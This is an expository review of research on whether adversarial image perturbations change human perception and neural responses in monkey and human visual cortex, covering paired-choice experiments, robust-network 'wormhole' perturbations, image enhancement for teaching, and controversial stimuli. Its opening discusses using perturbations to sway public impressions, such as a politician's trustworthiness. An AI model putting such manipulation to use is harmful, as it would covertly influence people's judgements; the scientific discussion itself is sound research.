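Veerabadran and colleagues worry that someone could use perturbations to influence people on a large scale. A weak effect on each person could still be reliable across a population, and a program can automatically perturb any number of images towards a chosen goal. They suggest that an attack might make a politician's photograph look slightly more cat-like, but they consider it an open question whether an attack could also target an impression such as trustworthiness. They say they did not directly test the practical implications.

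Sohl-Dickstein goes further in his talk, calling the targeted manipulation of people one of his largest medium-term fears about AI. He takes the experiments as a sign that the strong control attackers have over networks may carry over to people "to some degree".

If a million people each made one choice like those in Experiment 4 at ε = 2, about 520,000 would choose the targeted picture and 480,000 the other. But this estimate applies to a forced choice between two nearly identical pictures, where people have almost nothing else to base their choice on. When participants only had to say what a perturbed photograph showed, they relied on the visible object and made few errors even at ε = 16. Outside the laboratory, people usually have other reasons for their choices, so a voter who already has an opinion of a politician may be just as hard to influence.

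A network can learn to predict how trustworthy people will find a face, and an attacker could follow its gradient to raise the predicted trustworthiness as easily as they could follow the gradient for "cat". Psychologists have also shifted judgements of trustworthiness by subtly changing the contrast of particular parts of a face. The missing experiment would perturb photographs of faces within a small ε to raise their predicted trustworthiness, then ask people which version they trust more.

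No published experiment appears to have tested whether faint adversarial noise changes how much people trust a face. The nearest is *Subjective Face Transform using Human First Impressions* (2023), in which 54 people compared original faces with versions that a network had edited to look more or less trustworthy, dominant or attractive. Those edits changed the face itself, whereas an adversarial perturbation adds a faint pattern over it. In *Visual Persuasion* (2026), 154 people compared pictures, including versions optimised to sway the choices of vision-language models. That study comes closer to testing whether the same changes sway people and models, but it examined what makes a picture appealing rather than the effects of faint noise.

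## Perturbations made with robust networks that change what people report seeing

In the paired experiments, perturbations shifted people's choices by a few percentage points, and people still recognised the original object. Perturbations computed on robust networks have a much larger effect. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used such networks to perturb photographs of animals, and people then named the target category on most trials. They published the same study at NeurIPS as *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, so the two papers are not separate evidence.

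### Why these perturbations look like something

An attack follows the network's gradient, so the perturbation consists of patterns the network responds to. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras and colleagues found that the gradients of ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks lined up with visible features of the picture, such as edges.

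Non-robust features may explain why perturbations made with robust networks can change what people see. An ordinary network can benefit from using these features because nobody attacks it during training. A network trained against an attacker who can shift any pattern by ε does better to keep only the patterns whose average strength is larger than ε, since the attacker can reverse the rest. Changing that network's answer then requires a large change in the patterns it kept, which a person is more likely to see.

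That explains why the changes are visible, but not why they look like snouts and ears. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) proposes that robust networks resist changes that make a picture look less natural more than changes that turn one natural picture into another. Their gradients should then point towards more natural pictures. The paper compared gradients with independent estimates of that direction and found that the two became more similar as robustness increased to an intermediate level, then less similar beyond it.

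Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found that this effect also occurs without adversarial training. They used randomized smoothing, which makes a network more robust by combining its answers to many noisy copies of a picture.

For some years, the evidence that these gradients match human vision came mostly from researchers' own visual impressions. The 2020 review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* noted that an in-depth study with human subjects was still missing.

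### How Gaziv and colleagues made the pictures

Gaziv and colleagues used four versions of ResNet-50, a common convolutional network. One was trained normally, and each of the other three was trained against a different size of perturbation. The team sorted ImageNet photographs into nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. For each photograph they computed one untargeted perturbation and eight targeted ones, one towards each of the other categories.

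Their limit on the perturbation differs from ε, which caps the change to each pixel value separately. They capped the overall size of the perturbation, its ℓ2 norm:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

Here δᵢ is the change to pixel value i on a scale from 0 to 1, and n is 150,528, the number of values in a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. The largest possible distance, from an all-black picture to an all-white one, is √150,528, or about 388.

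Most of the main results use an ℓ2 budget of 30. Spread evenly over the picture, that changes each value by 255 × 30/388, or about 20 units on the usual scale of 0 to 255. For comparison, changing every value by ε = 2 would give an ℓ2 norm of 3. The norm would be 24 at ε = 16, the highest strength in the paired experiments, and 49 at ε = 32, the strength used in the flash experiment. So these perturbations were not especially small compared with those in the human experiments. The attack can also concentrate its budget, for instance by changing a tenth of the values by 62 units each and leaving the rest unchanged.

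The team chose a budget of 30 because random noise of that size hardly affects people. According to the supplement to *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, people misclassified 11.6% of clean photographs and 13.4% of those with random noise of this size.

The researchers recruited 119 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online platform for paid tasks. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds with no mask after it. Participants then chose the category that best described the picture from nine labelled buttons, with no time limit. Some trials showed only a blue circle or triangle. The team used mistakes on these trials to estimate how often each person answered at random, and corrected the scores accordingly. The average lapse rate was 4.9%, so the correction was small.

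### What people reported

The most effective network was trained against perturbations with a budget of 3. When the team used it for untargeted attacks at a budget of 30, about 90% of people's answers did not match the original category. With targeted attacks, people chose the target category 60% of the time.

Gaziv and colleagues understate the effect by comparing the 60% with the 11% expected from guessing among nine options, because people looking at a clear photograph of a turtle rarely guess. If their 11.6% of errors on clean photographs were spread evenly over the eight wrong categories, each would get about 1.5% of the answers. The target's share had already passed 10% at a budget of 9, or about 6 units per value.

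The same attacks on the ordinary network had only a very weak effect on people's accuracy, and the targeted ones did not make people more likely to choose the target. This is consistent with the small bias in the paired experiments, because here the attack used a single network and the visible turtle also influenced people's answers. A bias of two percentage points could easily go undetected in such a task.

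Another control blended a photograph from the target category into the original until the change reached the budget. Two photographs in this collection typically lie about 130 apart, so at a budget of 30 the mixture contained a little under a quarter of the second photograph. People reported the target no more often than for unaltered pictures. At the same budget, perturbations made with a robust network are evidently far more effective than blending in a real photograph.

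Networks trained with budgets in the middle of the range gave the best results, as expected from the work on gradients and natural-looking pictures. The network trained at a budget of 1 produced weaker effects on people, and the one trained at 10 needed larger perturbations to cause the same disruption.

In a follow-up at a perturbation budget of 20, the disruption stayed about the same for exposures up to 800 milliseconds. Elsayed and colleagues, by contrast, had reported that the effect of their perturbations mostly vanished with long viewing. An exposure of 800 milliseconds is still short, but it is plenty of time to recognise an animal, so haste can't explain these answers.

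The team also tested a second robust network of the same design, which they had not used to compute the perturbations. People needed about twice the perturbation strength to make as many errors as this network did. This modest difference in degree favours the hypothesis that people have a milder form of the networks' sensitivity. But the difference is small partly because adversarial training had made the network much harder to fool than an ordinary one.

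### Short paths between categories

Gaziv and colleagues call their perturbations "wormholes". They treat each possible image as a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions, one for each pixel value. In their experiments, people reported seeing a crab or a bird at some points near a photograph of a dog, in a region where researchers had expected them to keep seeing a dog. These points were less than a quarter as far from the original photograph as a typical unrelated photograph is.

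The paths did not depend on the set of starting photographs. People chose the target 51% of the time when the team started with pictures of the same animals from a different style of collection, 55% with arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media, and 70% with random coloured noise. The 70% figure is less impressive than it looks because the results were often unconvincing for some targets. Noise contains no other animal that people could choose instead, so a few suggestive features may have been enough, as with fooling images.

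The method also worked, though somewhat less well, for nine new targets such as koala, lobster and zebra. For these targets, the team moved each picture's internal representation in the network towards the average for 60 photographs of the new animal. The team could also target two categories at once, such as "frog" and "bird", and people's answers then often split between the two.

Gaziv and colleagues note that a 60% success rate suggests that small perturbations can't make people see every photograph as every category. Better models of human vision might find perturbations that theirs missed.

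Whether the paths are short depends on how one measures distance. A budget of 30 is enough to change 1,200 pixels by half their full range. That is enough for a grey line two pixels wide and 600 pixels long, nearly three times the width of the picture, and one could draw a recognisable cat with it. Nobody would call it a flaw in human vision if people saw the cat. Random noise of the same size leaves people unaffected because it doesn't depict anything. The wormholes show how little the pixels must change for people to see a new category, and finding them with networks took no human drawing skill, but the distance alone doesn't show that people are making a mistake.

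### The same method used to help people

An attack can also push a picture further towards its correct category. Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, including Gaziv and DiCarlo, used a robust network to raise the correct category's score (*L-WISE*, 2024). They showed 62 people animal photographs for 17 milliseconds each, with 16 categories to choose from. Accuracy rose from 75% on the originals to 84% on versions perturbed with a budget of 20. Three standard tools for improving contrast and lighting made no significant difference, although they changed the pictures more.

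Talbot and colleagues then taught people unfamiliar categories, such as four species of moth or four kinds of skin lesion. Participants trained with feedback, then took a test on new, unaltered photographs. The full method began training with enhanced versions of pictures that were easier according to the network, then gradually removed both kinds of help. The table gives average test accuracy for different kinds of training, where chance is 25%.

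| Training pictures | Moths | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Random and unaltered | 47% | 38% |
| Enhanced, with the enhancement fading over time | 58% | 45% |
| Enhanced, in shuffled order | 53% | 39% |
| Easier but unaltered, in shuffled order | 58% | 45% |
| Full method | 60% | 47% |

The most important result is that people did better on unaltered pictures. The network must therefore have strengthened features that real moths and lesions have, because false markings would have taught people to look for something absent from the test pictures. In one moth species, it enlarged the dark spots on the wings, which are a real marking of that species.

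Unaltered pictures that the network rated as easy helped about as much, so the enhancement may do little more than turn an average example into a clear one. It can also distort the image. At high perturbation budgets, benign moles all came to look like smooth, uniform blobs, and in one photograph of an antelope the network blurred or nearly erased the buffalo behind it. The antelope became easier to identify, but the scene had changed.

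Two other studies from 2025 support the link between robust networks and human categories. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) generated images without gradients, by searching for ones that strongly activate a network's output for a given class. People classified the images made with a robust network about as accurately as natural photographs, so the link does not depend on how gradient attacks work.

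*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) studied images near the boundary between two of a network's categories, hypothesizing that different people would see different things in them. It reports that limited data on people's choices was enough to match networks to this variation. It makes little sense to ask which viewers a perturbation fooled when they reliably disagree about what the image shows.

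### When the original label stops fitting

Engineers score a network's robustness by attacking a set of pictures and counting how often the network still gives the original label. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* argues that this score is misleading if the attack changes what the picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, used attacks with ε = 8 on their most robust CIFAR-10 network. It still classified 7,371 of the 10,000 test pictures correctly.

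Three members of the team then labelled the other 2,629 attacked pictures, choosing from the ten classes and marking their confidence as high or low. GPT-4, a large commercial model, labelled them too. The three people averaged about 64% correct, and each did much better when they later labelled the clean versions.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original class, or if one did so with high confidence. They called the remaining 727 pictures invalid. In 39% of these, or roughly 280, most labellers made the same wrong choice as the network. The researchers call these pictures "deceptive" and say the images clearly depict an object of the wrong class. They call the other invalid pictures, in which nobody could make out the original object, "ambiguous".

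So about one in nine of the attacks that fooled the network led most of the people to the same wrong answer. People were more accurate on the clean versions, which shows that the attack caused much of the error. Some of it may also come from the pictures themselves, because CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide and some are hard to recognize even when clean. A person who can't make out a blurry cat may well guess "dog", which is also a likely error for a network.

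If people would have labelled all of the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their average accuracy over the whole set would be 90.5%. Bartoldson and colleagues had separately predicted that networks would level off near 90% on this test even with unlimited computing power. They take the match as a sign that scores much above 90% are out of reach because many of the remaining pictures no longer show their original class. Excluding the 727 invalid pictures raises the network's score from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%.

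The match is suggestive, but the human responses came from three researchers who knew what the study was about. They also had only ten labels to choose from, so we can't tell from the result how many of the deceptive pictures would make someone say "frog" without a list.

A much more informal test had a similar result. In *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), Fort and Lakshminarayanan built a network that views a picture at several resolutions and combines the predictions of its different layers. Attacks on it produced changes that people could interpret, although it had no adversarial training. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025), Fort describes showing two attacked pictures to a lecture audience, with a short list of possible answers. The audience overwhelmingly called an attacked picture of a house a road, and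 an attacked picture of the sea a mountain, as the network had. Fort suggests that such attacks may have changed the features by which both people and networks recognise the scene. The two pictures, chosen for a lecture, illustrate this idea but don't show how common the effect is.

### Fooled, or right about a changed picture?

Elsayed and colleagues had to argue that their attack had not simply turned images of cats into images of dogs. That possibility is much harder to dismiss when the perturbations are made with robust networks. Gaziv and colleagues asked participants for the category that best described the picture on the screen, so "cat" could be the right answer for a picture perturbed toward that category.

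Researchers have interpreted the same behaviour in opposite ways. Gaziv and colleagues introduce the human sensitivity they looked for as a set of "bugs" in visual processing. Bartoldson and colleagues call their deceptive pictures invalid, which implies that the label is wrong, but they also present examples as evidence of "brittleness in human visual perception". These two descriptions conflict, because calling a picture a frog is not a sign of brittleness if the picture now shows a frog.

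*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) made limited changes to handwritten digits that turned them into different digits without changing a network's answer. It asked 40 people what they saw and treated their answers as correct, so when people read a new digit, it counted the network's old label as an error. Small changes can therefore alter a picture's class to people. On these digits, networks more resistant to standard attacks agreed with people less often, because they had learned to ignore changes that alter the digit people see.

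If the correct label for a picture is whatever most people say it shows, no perturbation can fool most people. Keeping the original label however much the picture changes would mean that even a complete repainting counted as a successful deception.

A better standard would compare the answers of people who only glance at a perturbed picture with those of people who can enlarge it, look for as long as they like, and say in their own words what it shows. If the people with more time say "dog" and those who glanced say "cat", the perturbation has fooled the second group, but if both say "cat", it has changed the picture. By this standard, the flash experiment found some real mistakes, because people with more time mostly gave the original label. The evidence from robust networks suggests instead that the perturbations changed the pictures, since the effect lasted through longer exposures and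 even the Livermore team, who were classifying pictures for a study about attacks, chose the wrong class for many of them.

It would also help to ask people both what each picture looks like now and what they think the camera recorded. Someone might answer "cat" to the first question and "dog, with something done to its face" to the second, which would mean that they had seen both the object and the alteration. People could not give that answer with the nine buttons. If they said that the camera had recorded a cat, they would be wrong about the photograph's origin, even if they described its current appearance correctly. That is the kind of deception that matters for forged evidence or news pictures.

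To have the networks' weakness, a person would have to call the original picture a dog and the perturbed one a cat while being unable to tell the two apart. The most telling comparison is therefore between the budget at which people notice a perturbation and the budget at which they change their answer. *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) briefly mentions pilot data in which perturbations with an ℓ2 budget of 5 were below the level at which people detected noise. In the targeted experiments of Gaziv and colleagues, the target's share of answers passed 10% only at a budget of 9 and reached 60% at 30, where the published examples show plainly visible changes. The two studies used different pictures and tasks, so they leave open what happens between 5 and 9. Gaziv and colleagues did not report whether their participants could see the perturbations.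 Measuring both thresholds in the same people would show which comes first.

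## Recordings from monkey and human visual cortex

A person's answer shows the effect of a perturbation only at the end of visual processing. Electrodes and brain scanners can detect the effect earlier, so researchers can test whether perturbations change the brain's responses as easily as a network's. Most of this work studies the inferotemporal cortex (IT) of monkeys, the late stage of the visual pathway that supports object recognition. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) loosely compare IT to the layer of a network just before the one that chooses a label. They had thought it unlikely that IT neurons would respond to perturbations that people can hardly see.

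### Attacking a neuron whose gradient is unknown

An attacker can calculate a network's gradient from its weights, but nobody can do this for a neuron. Guo and colleagues therefore attacked a stand-in, a network fitted to predict the neurons' responses, and checked whether the effect transferred to the monkey. They worked with 21 recording sites in one monkey's IT. A site is the spot around one electrode, which usually picks up several neighbouring neurons. Each day had four steps:

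1. For every site, the team computed one perturbation to raise the stand-in's predicted response and one to lower it, and kept whichever had the larger predicted effect.
2. They showed the monkey the clean and perturbed photographs for 100 milliseconds each.
3. They counted the electrical pulses, or spikes, at each site between 70 and 170 milliseconds after a picture appeared.
4. They retrained the stand-in on these responses and chose new photographs for the next day.

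The retraining works like adversarial training. If a perturbation exploited only a quirk of the stand-in, the neurons would not respond to it, and the retraining would tend to remove the quirk. At the smallest perturbation size, the effect on the neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second and sixth days.

The team defined a site's sensitivity as

s(b) = average over photographs x of [ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ b of |r(x) − r(x + δ)| ] / σ,

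where r is the site's response, b the ℓ2 budget and σ the standard deviation of the site's responses to clean photographs. Dividing by σ allows a comparison between spikes per second and the arbitrary units of a network. Because neurons never respond twice in exactly the same way, even a useless perturbation would seem to have some effect. The team therefore counted a change as negative if it went against the direction the stand-in had predicted, so that chance variation would cancel out.

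### Monkey neurons compared with network units

In an ordinary ResNet-50, perturbations changed the average unit's response by more than ten times its σ. The monkey's sites were about ten times less sensitive, as one would expect if primate vision is more robust than ordinary networks. But the units of two robust networks were slightly less sensitive than the monkey's sites.

The comparison probably understates the monkey's sensitivity. Guo and colleagues attacked the networks with full knowledge of their weights and kept the best of 100 attempts, but had only an approximate model of the neurons. However, adversarial training had prepared the robust networks for exactly this type of perturbation, at a budget of 3. The result provides little evidence about other kinds of change, and it comes from a single animal.

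IT neurons typically respond more to some kinds of object than to others. To raise the responses of 17 sites, the team perturbed pictures from the ImageNet category that had produced each site's weakest response, such as dogs. A budget of about 4, or 2.6 units per pixel value if spread evenly, was enough on average to match the response to the site's preferred category. At a budget of 10, the sites reached 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for natural pictures of the preferred category. The perturbed pictures usually did not look like the preferred category, so a site that responds most to faces, for example, is not simply a face detector.

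The smallest budget tested was 1, less than the change from turning a single pixel from black to white (√3, or about 1.73). Fifty people saw pairs of pictures in quick succession and said whether the two were identical. At a budget of 1, they were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Moving some neurons and leaving others alone

Guo and colleagues aimed each perturbation at one site and did not restrict its effect on the others. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) tried to produce a chosen pattern of activity across about ten IT sites at once. They ran six experiments in three macaques. On the first day they recorded responses to more than 10,000 photographs. Overnight they fitted a robust ResNet-50 to the responses and computed perturbations for new photographs.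 They showed the perturbed photographs to the monkey on the second day.

The change in the sites' responses is a list of numbers Δ, one for each of the n sites. The team split it into a part along the chosen direction û and a remainder:

intended effect = Δ · û, side effect = ‖Δ − (Δ · û)û‖ / √(n − 1).

In one experiment with seven sites, perturbations raised the responses of three sites, one at a time, by 5.4, 3.8 and 3.5 standard deviations, while responses at the other sites typically stayed close to their usual levels. The first of the three averaged 514 spikes per second with the perturbations, compared with at most 294 for any unaltered picture in the test.

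When the team targeted arbitrary combinations of sites, the intended effect averaged 2.7 standard deviations, roughly two and a half times the side effect. The ratio rose to about five when they averaged responses over many pictures, because the side effects differed between pictures and partly cancelled out. As a demonstration, they perturbed sequences of views from everyday scenes so that the average changes at six sites formed the MIT logo.

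The fitted network also predicted that no single pattern added to every photograph would change the neurons' responses consistently, so the perturbation would have to be tailored to each one.

Gaziv and colleagues describe the perturbations as nearly imperceptible, but they judged this by eye. Their procedure penalised side effects on other sites and set no limit on how much the pixels could change. They did not test whether the monkeys or people could see the perturbations or would name the pictures differently.

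### Robust networks steer neurons better

Both of these studies used a robust network as the stand-in. In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether that choice matters by recording from two macaques' face patches, regions of IT whose neurons respond strongly to faces. An ordinary and a robust ResNet-50 predicted the responses to natural photographs about equally well.

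The team then used each network to alter ten photographs. For every photograph they made 11 versions designed to change a site's response in even steps, from well below its response to the original to well above it. In the first monkey, the correlation between intended and measured responses averaged 0.86 for the robust network's pictures and 0.47 for the ordinary network's. In the second, the averages were 0.71 and 0.31. These averages cover only five sites per animal, but the gap is large and appeared in both monkeys.

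Prince and colleagues also made pictures for which one network predicted a strong response and the other a weak one. Only the robust network's predictions correlated positively with the neurons' responses. On visual inspection, its alterations emphasised the contours of faces, while the ordinary network's relied more on textures such as hair and fur. *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (2025), a conference abstract using the same technique, also reports good control with a robust self-attention network, so the advantage does not seem specific to ResNet-50.

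Prince's group has since published a larger comparison, which Reznik and colleagues cite as showing stronger neural control with robust networks. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (2026) reports that, in this comparison, networks that predicted neural responses well could not always control them, and that those that failed tended to produce fine-grained patterns that neurons respond to less. Some of these networks could still predict which of another network's pictures would work.

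The theory explains this with linear regression, and a small example shows how it can happen. Suppose photographs vary in only two unrelated ways, a coarse pattern with a variance of 100 and a fine one with a variance of 1. A neuron responds to the coarse pattern alone, but the fitted model has the rule

predicted response = coarse + 3 × fine.

On natural photographs, the predictions correlate with the neuron's responses at 100/√(100 × 109), about 0.96, so the model's mistake is hard to detect. An attack on the model puts most of its strength into the fine pattern, because the model weights that pattern more heavily than the coarse one. For a perturbation of size 1, the predicted response rises by √10, about 3.2, but the neuron's actual response rises by only 1/√10, about 0.3. If another network supplied a purely coarse perturbation, the faulty model would predict its effect correctly.

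Robust networks are probably better models of neurons because adversarial training discourages reliance on fine patterns. Their advantage also suggests that IT neurons give such patterns less weight than ordinary networks do.

### Altered faces shown to monkeys and people

In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) tested the same pictures on monkey neurons and human participants. They altered human faces to look like monkey faces, monkey faces to look like human faces, and patches of noise to look like human faces. The changes were large, typically 14 to 28 units per pixel value (ℓ2 budgets of about 21 to 43).

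One method used an ordinary ResNet-101 as a substitute for the brain, fitting it to the responses of 22 face-patch neurons from one monkey. The fitted model explained about 40% of the variation in the neurons' responses to new pictures. Other methods blended in a face from the target category, used CycleGAN (a network that translates one kind of picture into another), or attacked an ensemble of 14 ordinary networks, much as Elsayed and colleagues had done.

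The team trained a simple classifier to read a category from neural responses recorded in the face patches of two macaques. It told unaltered human and monkey faces apart with about 98% accuracy. The team then counted how often it placed an altered picture in the target category. Online participants sorted the same pictures into two categories after seeing each for at least a second.

Turning human faces into monkey faces was the hardest. At the highest strength, the stand-in's best pictures changed the classifier's output 19% of the time, and people called 64% of them monkeys. CycleGAN did slightly better on the neurons, at 21%, but its flipped control reached 16%, which was not significantly lower. For monkey faces altered towards human ones, even blurring and other untargeted damage often changed the classifier's output, so Yuan and colleagues did not interpret that result. Turning noise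 into a face was easy with simple blending, which succeeded 91% of the time on the neurons and 94% on people. This is not very surprising, because the blended image contains a faint face.

The ensemble attack was largely ineffective on both neurons and people. With only four or five answers per picture, the experiment could have missed a bias of a few percentage points like the one Veerabadran and colleagues found. Still, it shows that even a change of 28 units per pixel value can have little effect if the attacker computes it on ordinary networks. The mean squared change needed to alter the networks' own answers was more than 100 times smaller than that needed to alter people's, so the typical change per pixel value was roughly 11 to 19 times smaller. Yuan and colleagues note that this comparison favours the attack on networks, because anyone can optimise it directly.

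At this perturbation size, the images that affected monkey neurons also tended to affect people. Monkey and human responses matched as closely as the variation between individuals allowed. In five of six comparisons, they matched each other more closely than the networks matched either of them.

### Brain scans of people

Researchers rarely place electrodes in human visual cortex, so the evidence from people comes mainly from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). fMRI measures changes in blood flow, which follow the combined activity of the many neurons in each voxel, a small block of tissue.

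In *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images in Convolutional Neural Networks and the Human Brain*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2021) scanned three people, one of them an author, while they looked at 40 photographs, 40 perturbed versions of them and 40 fooling images. The scans covered the early visual areas V1 to V4 and the lateral occipital area, which responds to objects. AlexNet mislabelled the perturbed photographs and gave the fooling images the same labels as the original photographs.

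Brain activity largely followed what people saw. In the early areas, a perturbed photograph produced a pattern similar to the original's, but a fooling image did not. A model that predicted brain activity from unaltered photographs also worked for the perturbed ones but failed on the fooling images. In AlexNet, no layer before the output grouped the fooling images with the photographs whose labels they shared.

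These results fit the view that people and networks process such images differently, but they don't test how sensitive neurons are. Zhang and colleagues computed the images to fool AlexNet, not to change brain activity. They also rejected a set of fainter perturbations because people could hardly see the difference, reasoning that showing those would amount to showing the same picture twice. This assumes that the brain does not respond to changes people can't see, an assumption the monkey recordings call into question. A perturbed photograph also has nearly the same pixels as the original, so one would expect similar activity in early visual areas anyway.

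McNeal and Ratan Murty studied the areas of human cortex that respond most to faces, bodies and scenes. They fitted 14 pretrained networks and several robust ones to existing scans of four people who had viewed 1,000 ordinary photographs, but did not scan anyone looking at a perturbed picture. The networks predicted the scans about equally well, but a perturbation with a budget of 5 changed the predictions of the ordinary networks drastically and those of the robust networks much less.

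Perturbations computed on one ordinary network had little effect on the predictions of the others, so equally accurate models relied on different patterns. The robust networks needed larger perturbations, but these transferred better and a viewer could interpret them. Perturbations that raised the predicted response of the face area made a picture more face-like, and those for the scene area turned people into parts of the background.

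McNeal and Ratan Murty see the fragility of the ordinary models as a clear difference from the brain. They reason that brain responses should hardly change if people can't see the perturbation, although they acknowledge that the effect of such targeted noise on voxels is unknown. Guo and colleagues had already found that imperceptible perturbations can change the responses of IT sites in a monkey. Ordinary networks may still be far too sensitive to serve as models of the brain, but showing this requires scans of people looking at the perturbed pictures.

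The table separates measured brain responses to altered images from model predictions. Budgets are ℓ2 norms, with the equivalent change per pixel value in brackets.

| Study | Subjects and brain area | Size of the change | Evidence from the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | One monkey, IT | 1 to 10 (0.7 to 6.6 units) | Responses to perturbed photographs |
| Gaziv and colleagues, 2025 | Three macaques, IT | No set limit | Responses to perturbed photographs |
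| Prince and colleagues | Two macaques, face patches in IT | Not stated | Responses to altered photographs |
| Yuan and colleagues | Two macaques, face patches in IT | 21 to 43 (14 to 28 units) | Responses to altered faces and noise |
| Zhang and colleagues | Three people, V1 to V4 and lateral occipital area | No set limit | fMRI responses to perturbed photographs and fooling images |
| McNeal and Ratan Murty | Four people, face, body and scene areas | 5 in the main tests (3.3 units) | fMRI responses to unaltered photographs only; all effects of perturbations are model predictions |

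### Sensitive neurons and stable behaviour

A perturbation with a budget of about 4 can make an IT site respond to an image of a dog as strongly as to its preferred category, yet people who look at slightly perturbed dogs still report dogs. Guo and colleagues call this an apparent paradox. In Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo's 2023 experiments, people chose the target category more than 10% of the time only at a budget of 9.

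The paradox comes from comparing monkeys' neurons with people's reports. Guo and colleagues computed their perturbations for the sites they recorded in one monkey, and the human viewers' neurons may have responded less. Yuan and colleagues' findings suggest that large changes carry over between the species, but nobody has checked this for small ones. None of these studies recorded from a monkey while it categorised the perturbed pictures, so none shows neural responses changing while behaviour stays the same in one animal.

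Guo and colleagues suggest that primate behaviour may be less robust than it seems because nobody has attacked it as thoroughly as they attacked the neurons. Their substitute model learned from up to 100,000 samples, using 21 neural sites, whereas a participant gives one button press per trial. Reznik and colleagues cite a similar suggestion, that each visual system may have its own weak points, which stay hidden because it is so hard to target one observer. The large effects that Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo later obtained with robust networks give the idea some support, but those effects required larger perturbations than the effects on neurons did.

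Another possible answer is that the brain pools the activity of many neurons. If a decision depends on the average of 1,000 neurons, shifting one by 3 standard deviations moves the average by only 0.003 standard deviations. The 2025 recordings by Gaziv and colleagues fit this account, since the researchers could strongly change activity at one site while barely changing its neighbours. But pooling gives little protection against a perturbation that shifts many neurons together. Shifting all 1,000 by 0.1 standard deviations in the same direction would move the average by 0.1, over thirty times as much. An ordinary ResNet-50 also combines about 2,000 units to choose a label, and attackers fool it easily.

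Yuan and colleagues' classifier, which combined many neurons, changed its answer for only about a fifth of the human faces at a budget of 43. This appears to support pooling, but the perturbations may have been poor, because the team computed them on an ordinary network without refitting it to the neurons' responses to perturbed pictures. In the same test, people changed their answers more often than the classifier did, which is the reverse of the paradox.

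Gaziv and colleagues suggest that many patterns of IT activity may correspond to the same percept. A simple readout that chooses between nine animals depends on only eight differences between the animals' scores. If IT activity can vary in 1,000 independent ways, which they consider a low estimate, then 992 of these would have no effect on the choice. Only about 9% of the length of a shift in a random direction, √(8/1,000), would lie in the eight dimensions that affect the choice. The evidence for this proposal is weak so far, because it rests on the researchers' impression that their perturbed pictures looked almost unchanged.

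Some changes in high-level visual cortex do affect behaviour. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) reports that model-guided electrical stimulation of this region steered the visual behaviour of two macaques. The cortex might also correct its first response after the tenth of a second in which Guo and colleagues counted spikes, for instance through feedback connections.

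Pooling and ignored patterns of activity can explain why an attack on a single neuron leaves behaviour unchanged. They do not explain why an attack on the decision should need a larger perturbation, because such an attack would change the activity of many neurons together, in directions that affect the decision. For a direct test, researchers could record from a monkey trained to categorise pictures and fit a model to both its neurons and its choices. They could then compare two perturbations that change neural activity by the same amount, one in a direction that should change the monkey's choice and one in a direction that should not. If only the first changed its choices, the brain would be ignoring most of the change in activity that these studies measured.

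## Images on which robust networks and people disagree

Adversarial attacks can be used to test whether people share a network's mistakes. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, instead searched for images that two networks label differently and asked people what they saw. If one network labels an image a 7 and the other a 3, at least one has failed to predict what a person sees, and both have failed if the person sees no digit.

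Researchers call such an image a controversial stimulus. Unlike in an attack, the experimenters don't have to assume that the original label still fits after the pixels have changed, because they don't need a correct label until people have given their answers.

### Why ordinary pictures are a weak test

Accurate networks agree on nearly all ordinary test pictures, whatever features they use. If two networks that classify digits each misread 0.5% of the test digits, they can disagree on at most 1% of them. Golan and colleagues imagine a network that tells pets from wild animals by the traces a camera leaves in the image, because owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. Its answers would match people's on similar photographs, even though it used none of the features people look for.

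To find more revealing images, the team started from random noise and changed the pixels along the gradient of a score. For networks A and B and the digits 7 and 3, the score is

c(x) = min{ P_A(7 | x), 1 − P_A(3 | x), P_B(3 | x), 1 − P_B(7 | x) }.

Because the score equals the smallest of the four terms, it is high only if A detects a 7 and no 3 while B detects a 3 and no 7. The team aimed for a score of at least 0.75. They also adapted the networks' outputs so that each network could detect several digits in one image or none, as a person can.

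### Handwritten digits and small photographs

In the first experiment, 30 people viewed 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits. For every image, they rated how likely each of the ten digits was to be present. The researchers calculated how well the outputs of nine digit classifiers correlated with these ratings.

The preprint *Controversial stimuli* (2019) reports that most of the classifiers performed similarly on ordinary digits, with seven having correlations of 0.89 to 0.92. On controversial images, the same seven scored only 0.43 to 0.57. A network trained against perturbations with a limited ℓ2 norm scored 0.57, but one trained against perturbations with a cap on each pixel scored 0.46, hardly better than the 0.43 of an ordinary convolutional network. The benefit of adversarial training evidently depended on the kind of perturbation used.

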